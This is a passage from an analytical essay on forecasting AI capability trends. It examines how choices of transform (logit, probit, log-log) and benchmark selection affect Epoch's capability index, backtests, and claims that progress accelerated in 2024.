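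Some researchers also had a theoretical argument for the log-normal. If a person's sensitivity is the product of many independent factors, its distribution approaches a log-normal as the number of factors grows. Crump and colleagues tested how quickly this happens. In one calculation with ten factors, the log-normal matched the true curve well for risks between 10% and 90%, but it predicted a risk of one in 100 million where the true risk was one in 100,000. A sound theoretical reason for a transform can therefore hold in the middle of the range and fail in the tail. The two accounts of AI success given above, which assume that errors or working approaches occur at random, could fail in the same way.

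At a workshop in 2007, seventeen experts discussed what regulators should do instead. *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008) describes one proposal, model averaging, which weights each model's estimate by how well the model fits the data. Averaging makes the uncertainty explicit but can't remove it when the models fit about equally well. For the five AI scores, an equal-weight average of the three forecasts is 2.8 generations, the same as the probit's forecast, but this average doesn't show that the forecasts range from 1.2 to 4.3.

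Most of the experts preferred to draw a straight line from the lowest observed responses down to zero, unless they had enough evidence for another curve. They argued that background exposures and differences between people tend to smooth out thresholds across a population. That argument comes from biology and has no obvious counterpart for AI.

Adding biological detail to the models has not solved the problem either. In *What Role for Biologically Based Dose–Response Models in Estimating Low-Dose Risk?*, Crump, Chen and colleagues (2010) concluded that models of cellular and molecular processes had helped researchers test proposed mechanisms but had not made predictions of low-dose risk in humans more reliable.

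### Epoch AI's comparison of two link functions

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on the tails than a forecast for a single benchmark does, because it relies on harder benchmarks once easier ones saturate. Gregory Lewis, discussing his essay with a commenter, compared this to measuring with several rulers laid end to end. Even if the marks on each ruler are badly spaced, the measurement of a distance many rulers long will be roughly right.

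Suppose the record score on each new benchmark follows the same course as on the previous one, but a year later. Suppose also that the curve relating score to ability has the same shape on every benchmark, shifted only by difficulty. Then, whatever that shape, the ability implied by record scores rises over any year by the difference in difficulty between one benchmark and the next. If successive benchmarks overlap in time, these differences are all equal, so the trend rises by the same amount every year. The choice of curve affects only the path within each year.

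Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a cut-off straight line, which treats equal gains in percentage points as equal gains in ability until the score reaches a limit. They assessed both versions with ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the scores into ten parts and predicts each part from a fit to the other nine.

| | Logistic | Cut-off line |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.864 | 0.868 |
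| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| Akaike's criterion (lower is better) | −6490 | −6472 |
| Adjustable parameters | 253 | 253 |

The mean squared errors correspond to a typical miss of 9.9 percentage points for the logistic curve and 9.7 for the cut-off line. The cut-off line does slightly better on R² and squared error, but the logistic curve does better by 18 points on Akaike's criterion, here in the common form where lower is better. A gap that large would usually count as strong evidence. But both versions have the same number of parameters, so the penalty for complexity can't explain why the rankings differ. The scores don't give a clear reason to prefer either link function.

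The comparison also omits the cases most likely to bend the trend. Both curves are symmetric around 50%, so Ho and colleagues did not test an asymmetric link, such as the complementary log-log, which can steadily stretch the scale if slopes also differ between benchmarks. They also did not let the curve's shape vary between benchmarks. Doing so would remove the assumption of a shared shape, on which equal units depend.

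More importantly, they compared how well the two versions predict scores, but did not report the trend over time under the cut-off line. They did check the trend in other ways. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the index 100 times, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. A similar check with different link functions would have to compare the shape of the trend rather than its slope, because the size of a unit changes with the link. It could compare, for example, the share of the total gain that falls in the second half of the period.

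The commenter suggested such a check to see whether the apparent speed-up in the ECI survives, and Lewis expected it would. Lewis's guess is reasonable for symmetric curves, but nobody has shown that it holds for asymmetric ones.

### Which claims survive

For a single benchmark, some claims hold under every monotone transform, so nobody needs to refit anything to check them. Others usually depend on the scale:

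| Claim | Does it survive a change of transform? |
|---|---|
| One model scored higher than another | Yes |
| The record passed 80% in a certain month | Yes, if models had already passed it |
| One developer reached 80% eleven months after another | Yes |
| The pace changed abruptly on a certain date | Yes, if the transforms are smooth |
| Progress was steady, or gradually sped up | Usually not |
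| One release was a bigger advance than a later one | Usually not |
| The record will pass 99.9% in a certain month | Usually not |

An abrupt change in slope survives a smooth change of scale. If a line has a slope of b₁ just before a break and b₂ just after it, the transform multiplies both slopes by the same number, because that number depends only on the score, which is the same on both sides of the break. The ratio b₂/b₁ therefore stays the same, but only at the break itself. Forecasters estimate slopes from years of data on either side. Over those years a transform can stretch the later scores more than the earlier ones, which can change the estimated ratio.

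Claims about an index are slightly less secure than claims about one benchmark. A different link function gives different weight to high and low scores, so two models with similar results can swap ranks on the index.

Dates inside the observed range vary little between scales, even when a forecaster reads them off a fitted line. For the five invented scores, with the models numbered 1 to 5, the lines cross various levels at these points:

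| Level | Log-log | Logit | Probit | Complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 8.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| 99.9% | 11.2 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The four answers for 80% lie within a tenth of a generation of each other, because 80% is between the fourth and fifth models' scores. The answers for 99.9% are spread over five generations. For forecasts slightly beyond the data, the amount of disagreement is between these extremes. The sixth model is above 94% on all four lines, which may be enough for a developer deciding whether to prepare a harder test.

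Published error ranges usually exclude this spread. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They calculated the interval on the logistic scale, so it does not include uncertainty about the link function.

### What agreement between transforms is worth

Agreement between transforms is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Logit and probit rarely disagree within the observed range. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (Gündüz and Fokoué, 2015) gives a theoretical and computational justification for the old observation that the two are very similar. A forecaster who finds the same pace of progress on both scales has done little more than run the same analysis twice. Adding the log-log and complementary log-log makes the check harder to pass, because they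 stretch opposite ends of the range.

A forecaster can also make the check impossible for steady progress to pass by including every monotone transform in the list, because some transform will always turn a straight line into a curve. The outcome therefore depends on which transforms the forecaster considers defensible, and there is no neutral way to choose them. Publishing the list with the result at least lets readers object to a particular scale.

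Lewis thought that refitting the ECI under other links would be informative mainly if the results disagreed. He would not treat a speed-up as confirmed because it survived, since all the links might share the same fault, but he would treat its disappearance under another link as much stronger evidence against it. He is right as long as the link that removes the speed-up fits the scores about as well as the others. If it fits badly, as the complementary log-log would in the five-score example with 1,000 questions per model, the disagreement is no reason to doubt the speed-up.

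## Predicting withheld questions and later models

Refitting a trend on several scales uses scores that the forecaster has already seen. Predicting scores not used in the fit is a harder check. Forecasters can withhold some of a model's scores and predict them from its other scores, which tests the measurement model. For the ECI, this means testing the assumptions that one ability explains all the scores and that every benchmark's response curve has the same shape. Forecasters can also predict the scores of later models, which tests the trend over time.

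A scale can pass either test and fail the other. If every AI developer stopped work tomorrow, the ECI's equation could still correctly predict how existing models would do on benchmarks they had not taken, but the forecast of 14 more points a year would fail. Conversely, the top score on a benchmark could rise as forecast for years even if its questions tested several unrelated skills.

### Comparing errors across scales

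An error in logits and an error in probits are in different units, so their sizes do not show which forecast was better. Take the invented scores of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% again. For the sixth model, the logit line predicts 96.4% and the probit line 97.4%. If that model scores 96.8%, the errors are:

| | Error on the line's own scale | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Logit line | 0.11 | 0.4 |
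| Probit line | 0.09 | 0.6 |

The probit line has the smaller error on its own scale, but the logit line gives the better forecast. A fair comparison requires converting both predictions to pass rates before measuring their errors. Measuring those errors in percentage points is also a choice, because it gives a rise from 98% to 99% the same weight as one from 50% to 51%, although the first halves the failure rate. Someone who cares mainly about rare failures could compare proportional errors in the failure rate instead, as long as they use the same measure for every forecast.

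Forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of scores need a correction. Such a forecast is a density, meaning probability per unit of the scale, and a common way to score it is to take the logarithm of the density at the score the model actually gets. If f is the density on a transformed scale g, the density on the pass-rate scale is

f(g(p)) · g′(p),

where g′(p), called the Jacobian, is the rate at which the transformed score changes with the pass rate. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance to scores between 89.5% and 90.5%. That interval is 0.111 units wide in logits and 0.057 in probits, so the densities are about 0.90 and 1.75. The forecaster who used probits seems to have been nearly twice as confident, though the two forecasts are the same. Multiplying by the Jacobian, 11.1 for the logit and 5.7 for the probit, gives a density of 10 for both.

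Without this correction, comparisons can be badly misleading. Kearns fitted the same kind of model to raw pass rates and to pass rates after a logistic transform. Akaike's criterion, where lower is better, was about −220,000 for the raw rates and +219,000 for the transformed rates. The transform spreads the rates out and so lowers their probability densities, which means the gap isn't evidence for using the raw rates. Kearns recognised that the likelihoods weren't comparable and used other measures of fit, on which the transformed rates did better.

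A forecaster can avoid the correction by predicting the number of right answers, because the chance of exactly 484 right answers out of 500 does not depend on the scale used to calculate it.

Prediction errors also need to be compared with those of a simple baseline. An average error of five percentage points is poor if all models score between 90% and 95% on a benchmark, but excellent if scores have been rising by 30 points a year. For later models, sensible baselines are the current record and a straight line fitted to the raw percentages. For withheld scores, the average score of other models on the same benchmark is enough.

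### Predicting a model's missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compared transforms directly. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then hid some of these scores and tried to recover them, combining seven transforms with twelve prediction methods. Among the combinations that could predict every missing score, the best used logits and described each model by two numbers. Its median error was 4.6 percentage points.

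This comparison is fair because they measured the error in score points. It supports the logit as a practical choice but does little to distinguish it from similar curves. In the five-score example, the logit and probit lines differed by at most 0.9 points within the observed range, far less than 4.6. The scores are also noisy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test can change a model's score by 1 to 3 points, and that using different testing software can change it by more than 5.

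Describing each model by two numbers seems to conflict with the ECI, which uses one. But a two-number method of this type writes the logit of a score as u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where the u's belong to the model and the v's to the benchmark. The ECI's equation has the same form:

α_b(C_m − D_b) = C_m · α_b + 1 · (−α_b D_b).

Its second number is 1 for every model, so success with two numbers doesn't by itself prove that there are two kinds of ability.

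Models' differing strengths are stronger evidence against a single ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A forecast based on one capability number will miss such differences, whatever its link function.

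Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models. For each one, they used only data from before its release, plus five of the new model's own scores, and the median error was 4.83 points. This is a test of the measurement model rather than a forecast of progress, because the five scores already show how capable the new model is. The method does not predict when a model that capable will appear.

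Withheld scores usually fall within the range of known scores, but forecasts of dangerous capabilities extend beyond that range. Kearns tested this harder kind of prediction. For each of 19 reasoning tests, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 tests. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld test to link those capabilities to it, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's own model, 1.47 for a rival model that summarised the scores by their main patterns of variation, and 3.56 for a baseline that used only model size.

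Kearns's model clearly beat the baseline, but its lead over the rival was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that lead came from a single test, Temporal sequences. Kearns measured errors on a transformed scale that stretches each test by a different amount, so one test can dominate the average. If the errors had been measured in percentage points, none could have exceeded 100.

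### Comparing the curves of two benchmarks

Researchers can also check whether two benchmarks share a curve shape by plotting models' scores on one against their scores on the other. If the two curves differ only by a sideways shift, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1 once both sets of scores are on the right scale. If the curves share a shape but differ in steepness, as the ECI allows, the line is still straight but its slope isn't 1. A curved plot would count against a shared shape on that scale.

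Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, made this comparison for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro:

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.98 |
| Probit | 1.04 |
| Raw percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

On the logit and probit scales, the two benchmarks look like copies of each other shifted sideways. But only six models had scores on both, and the 95% confidence interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 models, if their scores were as noisy and as spread out as those of the six. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so a different slope could have come from the content instead of the scale.

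### Leaving out whole benchmarks

Ho and colleagues also left out whole benchmarks, but they did so to see whether the trend would change and did not try to predict the missing scores. The pace stayed broadly the same across their 100 refits on random subsets, so it doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. But every refit used the same logistic link, so the refits could have agreed equally closely even if all the benchmarks shared an asymmetric curve.

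They also looked for signs that developers train for particular benchmarks, or publish only the results that make their models look good. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers had published a score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others.

Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues repeatedly split the benchmarks at random to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The share of random splits that did so (the p-value) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark fixed the zero and unit of the scale.

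This is not clear evidence of gaming, but a test with so few benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. For a trend, it also matters whether the gap is growing, which an average over all models can't show. A constant gap of 0.12 units would raise every model equally and leave the slope unchanged. If the gap had grown from zero to 0.12 within one year, it would account for about a fifth of that year's apparent progress on the reported benchmarks.

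Benchmark designers often build new tests around what current models get wrong, so a model's ECI score can depend on benchmarks designed in response to that model. A commenter on Gregory Lewis's essay proposed fitting each model's score using only benchmarks older than the model. This would also make the index closer to what a forecaster could have calculated at the time.

The drawback of using only older benchmarks is that new models score near the maximum on many of them, which leaves less information about how the models differ. Developers have also had longer to train for those benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. A less strict approach would keep all the benchmarks but allow each one a different slope for models released before it and models released after it. Lewis guessed that using only older benchmarks would slightly weaken the recent speed-up in the ECI but not remove it.

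### Three earlier studies of forecasting

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) fitted S-shaped curves to benchmark scores against the logarithm of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Its predictions for models with ten times as much compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average, so a smooth overall trend can hide tasks that are hard to forecast. Kearns later fitted similar curves using model size instead of compute, and found that they explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

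Compute predicts capability imperfectly because some developers get more capability from the same amount of compute than others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used three capability numbers calculated from each model's scores on standard benchmarks. A logistic curve converted these numbers into a predicted score on another task. The paper fitted the curve to 47 weaker models, tested it on 30 stronger ones, and measured errors on the pass-rate scale.

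Ruan and colleagues chose four tasks on which earlier researchers had seen abilities appear suddenly as models grew. Their curves, fitted to models that did badly on the tasks, predicted the rise much more accurately than curves based on compute. For two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff between weaker and stronger models after finding that many of the weaker ones already scored close to 100%. The change made the test harder, but it also shows why such cutoffs are best chosen in advance.

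In May 2024 they registered their fitted curves, and in September they checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves again predicted the scores well. This is a success for a logistic link fixed in advance, although the test did not compare it with other links. Each prediction required the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so the study made no claim about when models would reach any level of ability.

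*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts dates and compares six ways to predict a benchmark score from a release date or an amount of compute. Two fit a logistic curve directly. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability, then a logistic curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two models. The other, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

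Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models into four groups by date and repeatedly used the earlier groups to predict the leading models in the next one. The typical errors (root mean squares, in percentage points) were:

| Method | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the benchmark | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The direct method from release date assumes that progress on each benchmark is a straight line in logits. Using PC-1 as an intermediate step cut the error by a third, which somewhat supports drawing the line on a combined index. This result doesn't support any particular link function, since all six methods ended with the same logistic curve. PC-1 also saturates once its component benchmarks do, so the straight line in the most accurate method was on a scale that could not keep rising. That did little harm over the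 test periods, some of which were only two months long.

Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo method to forecast scores for January 2026. They predicted that a model with heavily tuned software around it would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified. The highest score developers had announced by then was about 81%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was about six points too high. The researchers had worried that it would be too low, because they had not allowed for gains from reasoning models.

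They also expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which made the forecast almost impossible to refute.

### How forecasts compared with later models

Ho and colleagues tested the ECI trend by extending the line as it stood at the start of September 2024, a date they chose because it was the worst one for the forecast. Over the following year, the leading models did slightly better than the line predicted. All the models that set new records after the cutoff were reasoning models, such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Ho and colleagues included sparser data from before 2023, the overall trend fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year and the forecast missed by more, so the forecast also depended on where the line began.

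This miss is little evidence for or against the logistic link, because developers had found a new way of training models and a line on another scale could have missed that too. A stricter backtest would also re-estimate all the capability scores using only data available in September 2024, since later benchmarks can change the estimates for earlier models.

A forecast can also be too high if progress levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes S-shaped growth over time as an alternative to METR's exponential trend, with separate curves for base capability and reasoning. The early part of an S-curve is almost exponential, so past data can fit both, and only later models can show whether the curve is flattening. The paper also tries splines, which join short polynomial pieces. A spline can follow almost any past trend closely, so testing it on later models is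 even more important.

So far, most forecasters have expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Forecasters with strong records in geopolitics, known as superforecasters, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts were:

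| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

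Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most but still too low, partly because Todd had split the difference between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. Todd also admits misjudging progress on a logarithmic curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks as large as one from 10% to 20%.

That lesson depends on the transform. Going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 40% to 80% on a logarithmic scale, but only as large as going from 40% to 58% in logits. The two scales nearly agree for low scores, but FrontierMath scores had risen above that range by the end of 2025.

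A rough calculation shows how much a different transform could have helped. GPT-5 scored 27% on FrontierMath in August 2025, and the record reached 40% about five months later. Any two scores lie on a straight line on every scale. Extending each line by another nine months, to September 2026, gives:

| Scale | Forecast | Shortfall from 94% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change (baseline) | 40% | 54 |
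| Log-log | 62% | 32 |
| Percentage points | 63% | 31 |
| Probit | 65% | 29 |
| Logit | 66% | 28 |
| Complementary log-log | 71% | 23 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 81% | 13 |

The transforms' predictions differ by up to 19 points, but all are too low, because the record rose faster than in the previous five months on every scale. The logarithm of the percentage came closest, even though its line passes 100% around the end of 2026 and so cannot be right for long. It did well here because a straight line in the logarithm curves upward in the percentage, and scores happened to jump in this period. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence for a transform.

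Some forecasts don't use a scale, so the choice of transform can't explain their errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like those with a Millennium Prize was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which its AI agents had found.

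### A test fixed in advance

To decide between transforms, researchers need targets on which the transforms disagree by more than forecasts usually miss. Suppose they had seen only the first three invented scores, 10%, 25% and 50%, and fitted a line on each scale. The forecasts for the next two models would be:

| Scale | Fourth model | Fifth model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-log | 68% | 81% |
| Percentage points | 68% | 88% |
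| Probit | 74% | 90% |
| Logit | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary log-log | 84% | 99% |

Logit and probit are too close for such a test. Even at the sixth model, where they differ by one point, it would take about 2,000 questions to tell them apart reliably, and that assumes models follow the lines exactly and the answer key has no mistakes. The asymmetric scales are better to test because each differs from the logit by about nine points at the fifth model. They also matter more for the ECI, because an asymmetric curve is more likely to bend its trend.

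One result would still not be enough to choose between the logit and log-log forecasts. Suppose forecasts typically miss by 8 points, as those from Pimpale and colleagues' best method do, and the errors follow a bell curve. A score of 90% would be only 1.9 times as probable under the logit forecast as under the log-log one. Five independent results like this would favour the logit forecast by more than 20 to 1. But results for the same model on five benchmarks aren't independent, because a model that is ahead of the trend will tend to score higher than expected on all of them.

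Withheld scores avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers could estimate a model's ability from benchmarks where it scores in the middle of the range, then predict its scores on benchmarks where it should be near the top or bottom. A sudden jump in progress would not spoil this test, because researchers would not need to forecast when a model of that ability would appear. This would be the better way to choose a link function. Later models could then test the trend with that function fixed.

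Before collecting the results, the researchers would have to publish the transforms, the assumed spread of errors, the baselines and the scoring rule. The number of right answers is a good quantity to forecast because scoring it needs no Jacobian. They would also have to say which models count and what software those models may use. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set-up, but the best public set-up for the same model reached 62%, so a forecast could be right for one set-up and badly wrong for the other.

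A forecast and its test also need to use the same version of the benchmark. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new version against the old was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A correct forecast of growth on the old version would therefore look too low if it were checked against the new one.

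Leading models usually saturate a benchmark in one to three years, so the researchers must choose one on which these models still score low and finish the test before they saturate it. The researchers should also state what result would make them give up a transform. For instance, they could drop any transform that gave the actual numbers of right answers less than a twentieth of the probability that its best rival gave them.

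## When a bend in the line counts as acceleration

A trend in AI capability can turn upward for two reasons. Models may have begun to improve faster, or a unit near the top of the scale may stand for less ability than a unit lower down. The slope ratio combines the two:

measured slope ratio = true speed-up × (size of an early unit ÷ size of a late unit).

If each late unit on a scale contains half as much ability as an early one, models that improve steadily cross the late units twice as fast. The slope ratio is then 2, even though progress hasn't sped up. If the true pace has halved, the ratio on the same scale is 1 and the slowdown doesn't show.

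A scale whose units shrink gradually is a smooth transform, so it can bend a straight line into a curve but can't create a corner, where the slope changes abruptly. But leading models come out only a few times a year, and with so few data points a corner and a gentle curve look much alike.

### Fitting two lines

To measure a bend, forecasters usually fit two straight segments that meet at a break date τ:

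C(t) = a + b₁t up to τ, and C(t) = a + b₁τ + b₂(t − τ) after τ.

The slope ratio, b₂/b₁, is the slope after the break date τ divided by the slope before it. Forecasters can set τ themselves or use a fitting program to find the date that brings the two segments closest to the data. Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, and searching for the best-fitting τ tends to select the date at which random scatter looks most like a change of pace.

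The formula also cannot represent a single jump. If capability jumps once and then rises at its old pace, the fit shows the jump as a steeper slope when only one or two models have come out since.

### The bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted two line segments to the leading models and used a program to locate the break, which came out at April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year after it, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the public ECI. The second rate is 1.95 times the first. They had decided to count only ratios above 2 as an acceleration, so by their own rule this one narrowly missed. Epoch AI has since described the same bend as a 90% acceleration, and it finds a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting about six months after the first.

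The weak part of this result is the earlier slope. Epoch AI's published scores show how much it depends on where the earlier period begins. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record rose by 16.6 points a year. The table compares that pace with the pace before April 2024, measured from three different starting points, each of which was the record at the time:

| Start of the earlier period | ECI | Points a year until April 2024 | Slope ratio |
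|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM, December 2021 | 109.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 118.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | 1.4 | 12 |

A line fitted through all the record-setting models is less sensitive to error in any one score than a line between two of them, but the early scores are still imprecise. The confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which equals about two years of progress at 8 points a year. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro is less than half as wide.

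The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out five months after the break. By then Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, had raised the record by 5 points. Either something else started the acceleration, or the data can't date it to within a few months.

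### False alarms

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true pace. In a typical run, they generated 30 benchmarks and about 600 models spread over ten years, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated abilities from the scores alone and looked for a break in the trend.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, the size of the speed-up had little effect on detection time.

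In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one an average of 38% of the time. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period examined. Ho and colleagues concluded that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further, but that a detection should not be treated as proof.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method detects every real doubling. In 100 such situations, it would produce 20 true alarms and, at the average false-alarm rate, about 30 false ones. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of a doubling from 20% to 40%. At the lowest false-alarm rate, the probability would rise to 64%, and at the highest, to 32%.

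These figures apply to a scale that works. The simulated models had only one kind of ability, and the simulated benchmarks got harder at a steady rate, so noise caused the false alarms. Real benchmarks also changed in kind at about the time of the bend.

### Whether new benchmarks bent the line

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that this change could explain the 2024 bend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. In the ECI's fit, the newer benchmarks average about 1.5 times the discrimination, or steepness, of the older ones. When Lewis turned off regularisation, a penalty that pulls the discrimination estimates towards zero, the ratio rose to about 2.

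A fit that treats all benchmarks as equally steep can overstate progress on the steeper ones. Going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of ability on a benchmark with a discrimination (steepness) of 1, but only two-thirds of a unit on one with a discrimination of 1.5. A fit that assumed a discrimination of 1 for both would estimate a one-unit gain on each, overstating progress on the steeper benchmark by half.

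But the figure of 1.5 comes from the fit itself, so the fit already accounts for it. Higher discrimination can bend the trend only if the fit underestimates it. The penalty may cause such an underestimate, though Lewis thinks its effect is mild.

In Lewis's other mechanism, new benchmarks change the mix of abilities the index measures. This can happen even if the fit estimates discrimination correctly, as long as models have more than one kind of ability. Suppose knowledge improves by 1 unit a year and reasoning by 4, both at a constant pace. An index weighted 80% to knowledge and 20% to reasoning rises by 1.6 units a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by 3.4. The slope ratio is 2.1, although neither skill has sped up. The ECI doesn't set its weights this directly, but the benchmarks it includes have a similar effect.

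Lewis looked for signs of this in smaller sets of tests. WeirdML, a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination, shows no acceleration in 2024. A set of mathematics benchmarks does show acceleration, but Lewis thought it looked smaller than in the full index. Only one benchmark in that set, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than the others'. METR's time horizon also joins an easier set of tasks to a harder one, so its bend may have the same cause and may not be independent confirmation.

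WeirdML is the most interesting of these cases because its tasks stay the same, so the mixture of skills it tests can't change. But a real speed-up may not show up on a single benchmark, especially if reasoning training did little to improve the skills it tests.

Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if newer benchmarks do separate models more sharply and the fit handles this correctly. It could also appear because most of the tested models are recent. On benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for them, these models mostly score near the top or bottom, which can make the benchmarks' estimated discrimination low. Lewis admits that the dividing line at 2024 is arbitrary and that he had to look up some of the benchmarks' release dates himself.

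In the discussion below the essay, he and the commenter Charlie proposed ways to test the explanation. Besides changing the link function and leaving out benchmarks newer than the model, researchers could:

- build an index only from benchmarks with about the same discrimination;
- use only benchmarks that cover the range of ability on both sides of the 2024 break;
- rate each benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it needs, then see whether reweighting them removes the bend.

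The second of these would be the most informative. If the same questions distinguish between models both before and after the break, neither a new mixture of skills nor a smooth stretching of the scale can create an abrupt bend. GPQA Diamond, released in November 2023, is a candidate. But few benchmarks cover both sides of the break, so the result would be noisy.

The bend might still be meaningful even if tests confirm Lewis's explanation. Lewis concedes that reasoning may matter more as models become more capable, in which case an index ought to give it more weight. Anyone forecasting when AI will be able to do AI research has good reason to care about reasoning and coding in particular. The evidence so far supports a faster rise in scores on recent, reasoning-heavy tests from 2024 onwards, but it does not support the claim that general ability began improving twice as fast.

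### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies the same method to the company's own models. Its index, the AECI, comes from a joint fit to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal scores, so AECI values aren't directly comparable to the public ECI.

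For the trend, Anthropic uses the best-scoring configuration of each model and leaves out models that don't set a new company record. As a result, the line up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is based on only eight models.

Anthropic tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI, and moving the break by one model takes the measured ratio from below 2 to far above it.

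The higher ratio depends on one new model, Mythos Preview, which came out two months after the break. If Anthropic had announced it two months later with the same score, the same gain would have taken four months instead of two, and the slope after the break would have been about half as steep.

When Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, the upward bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic also ran what it calls a walk-forward analysis to find out whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. For each past release, it refitted the whole index using only the data available on that date. This is a good check because the newest model always has the fewest suitable tests. Anthropic gives no figures for the result.

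It lists the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. The error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so they reflect the effect of leaving out some of Anthropic's tests but not the effect of using different kinds of tests. They also leave out uncertainty about the logistic curve.

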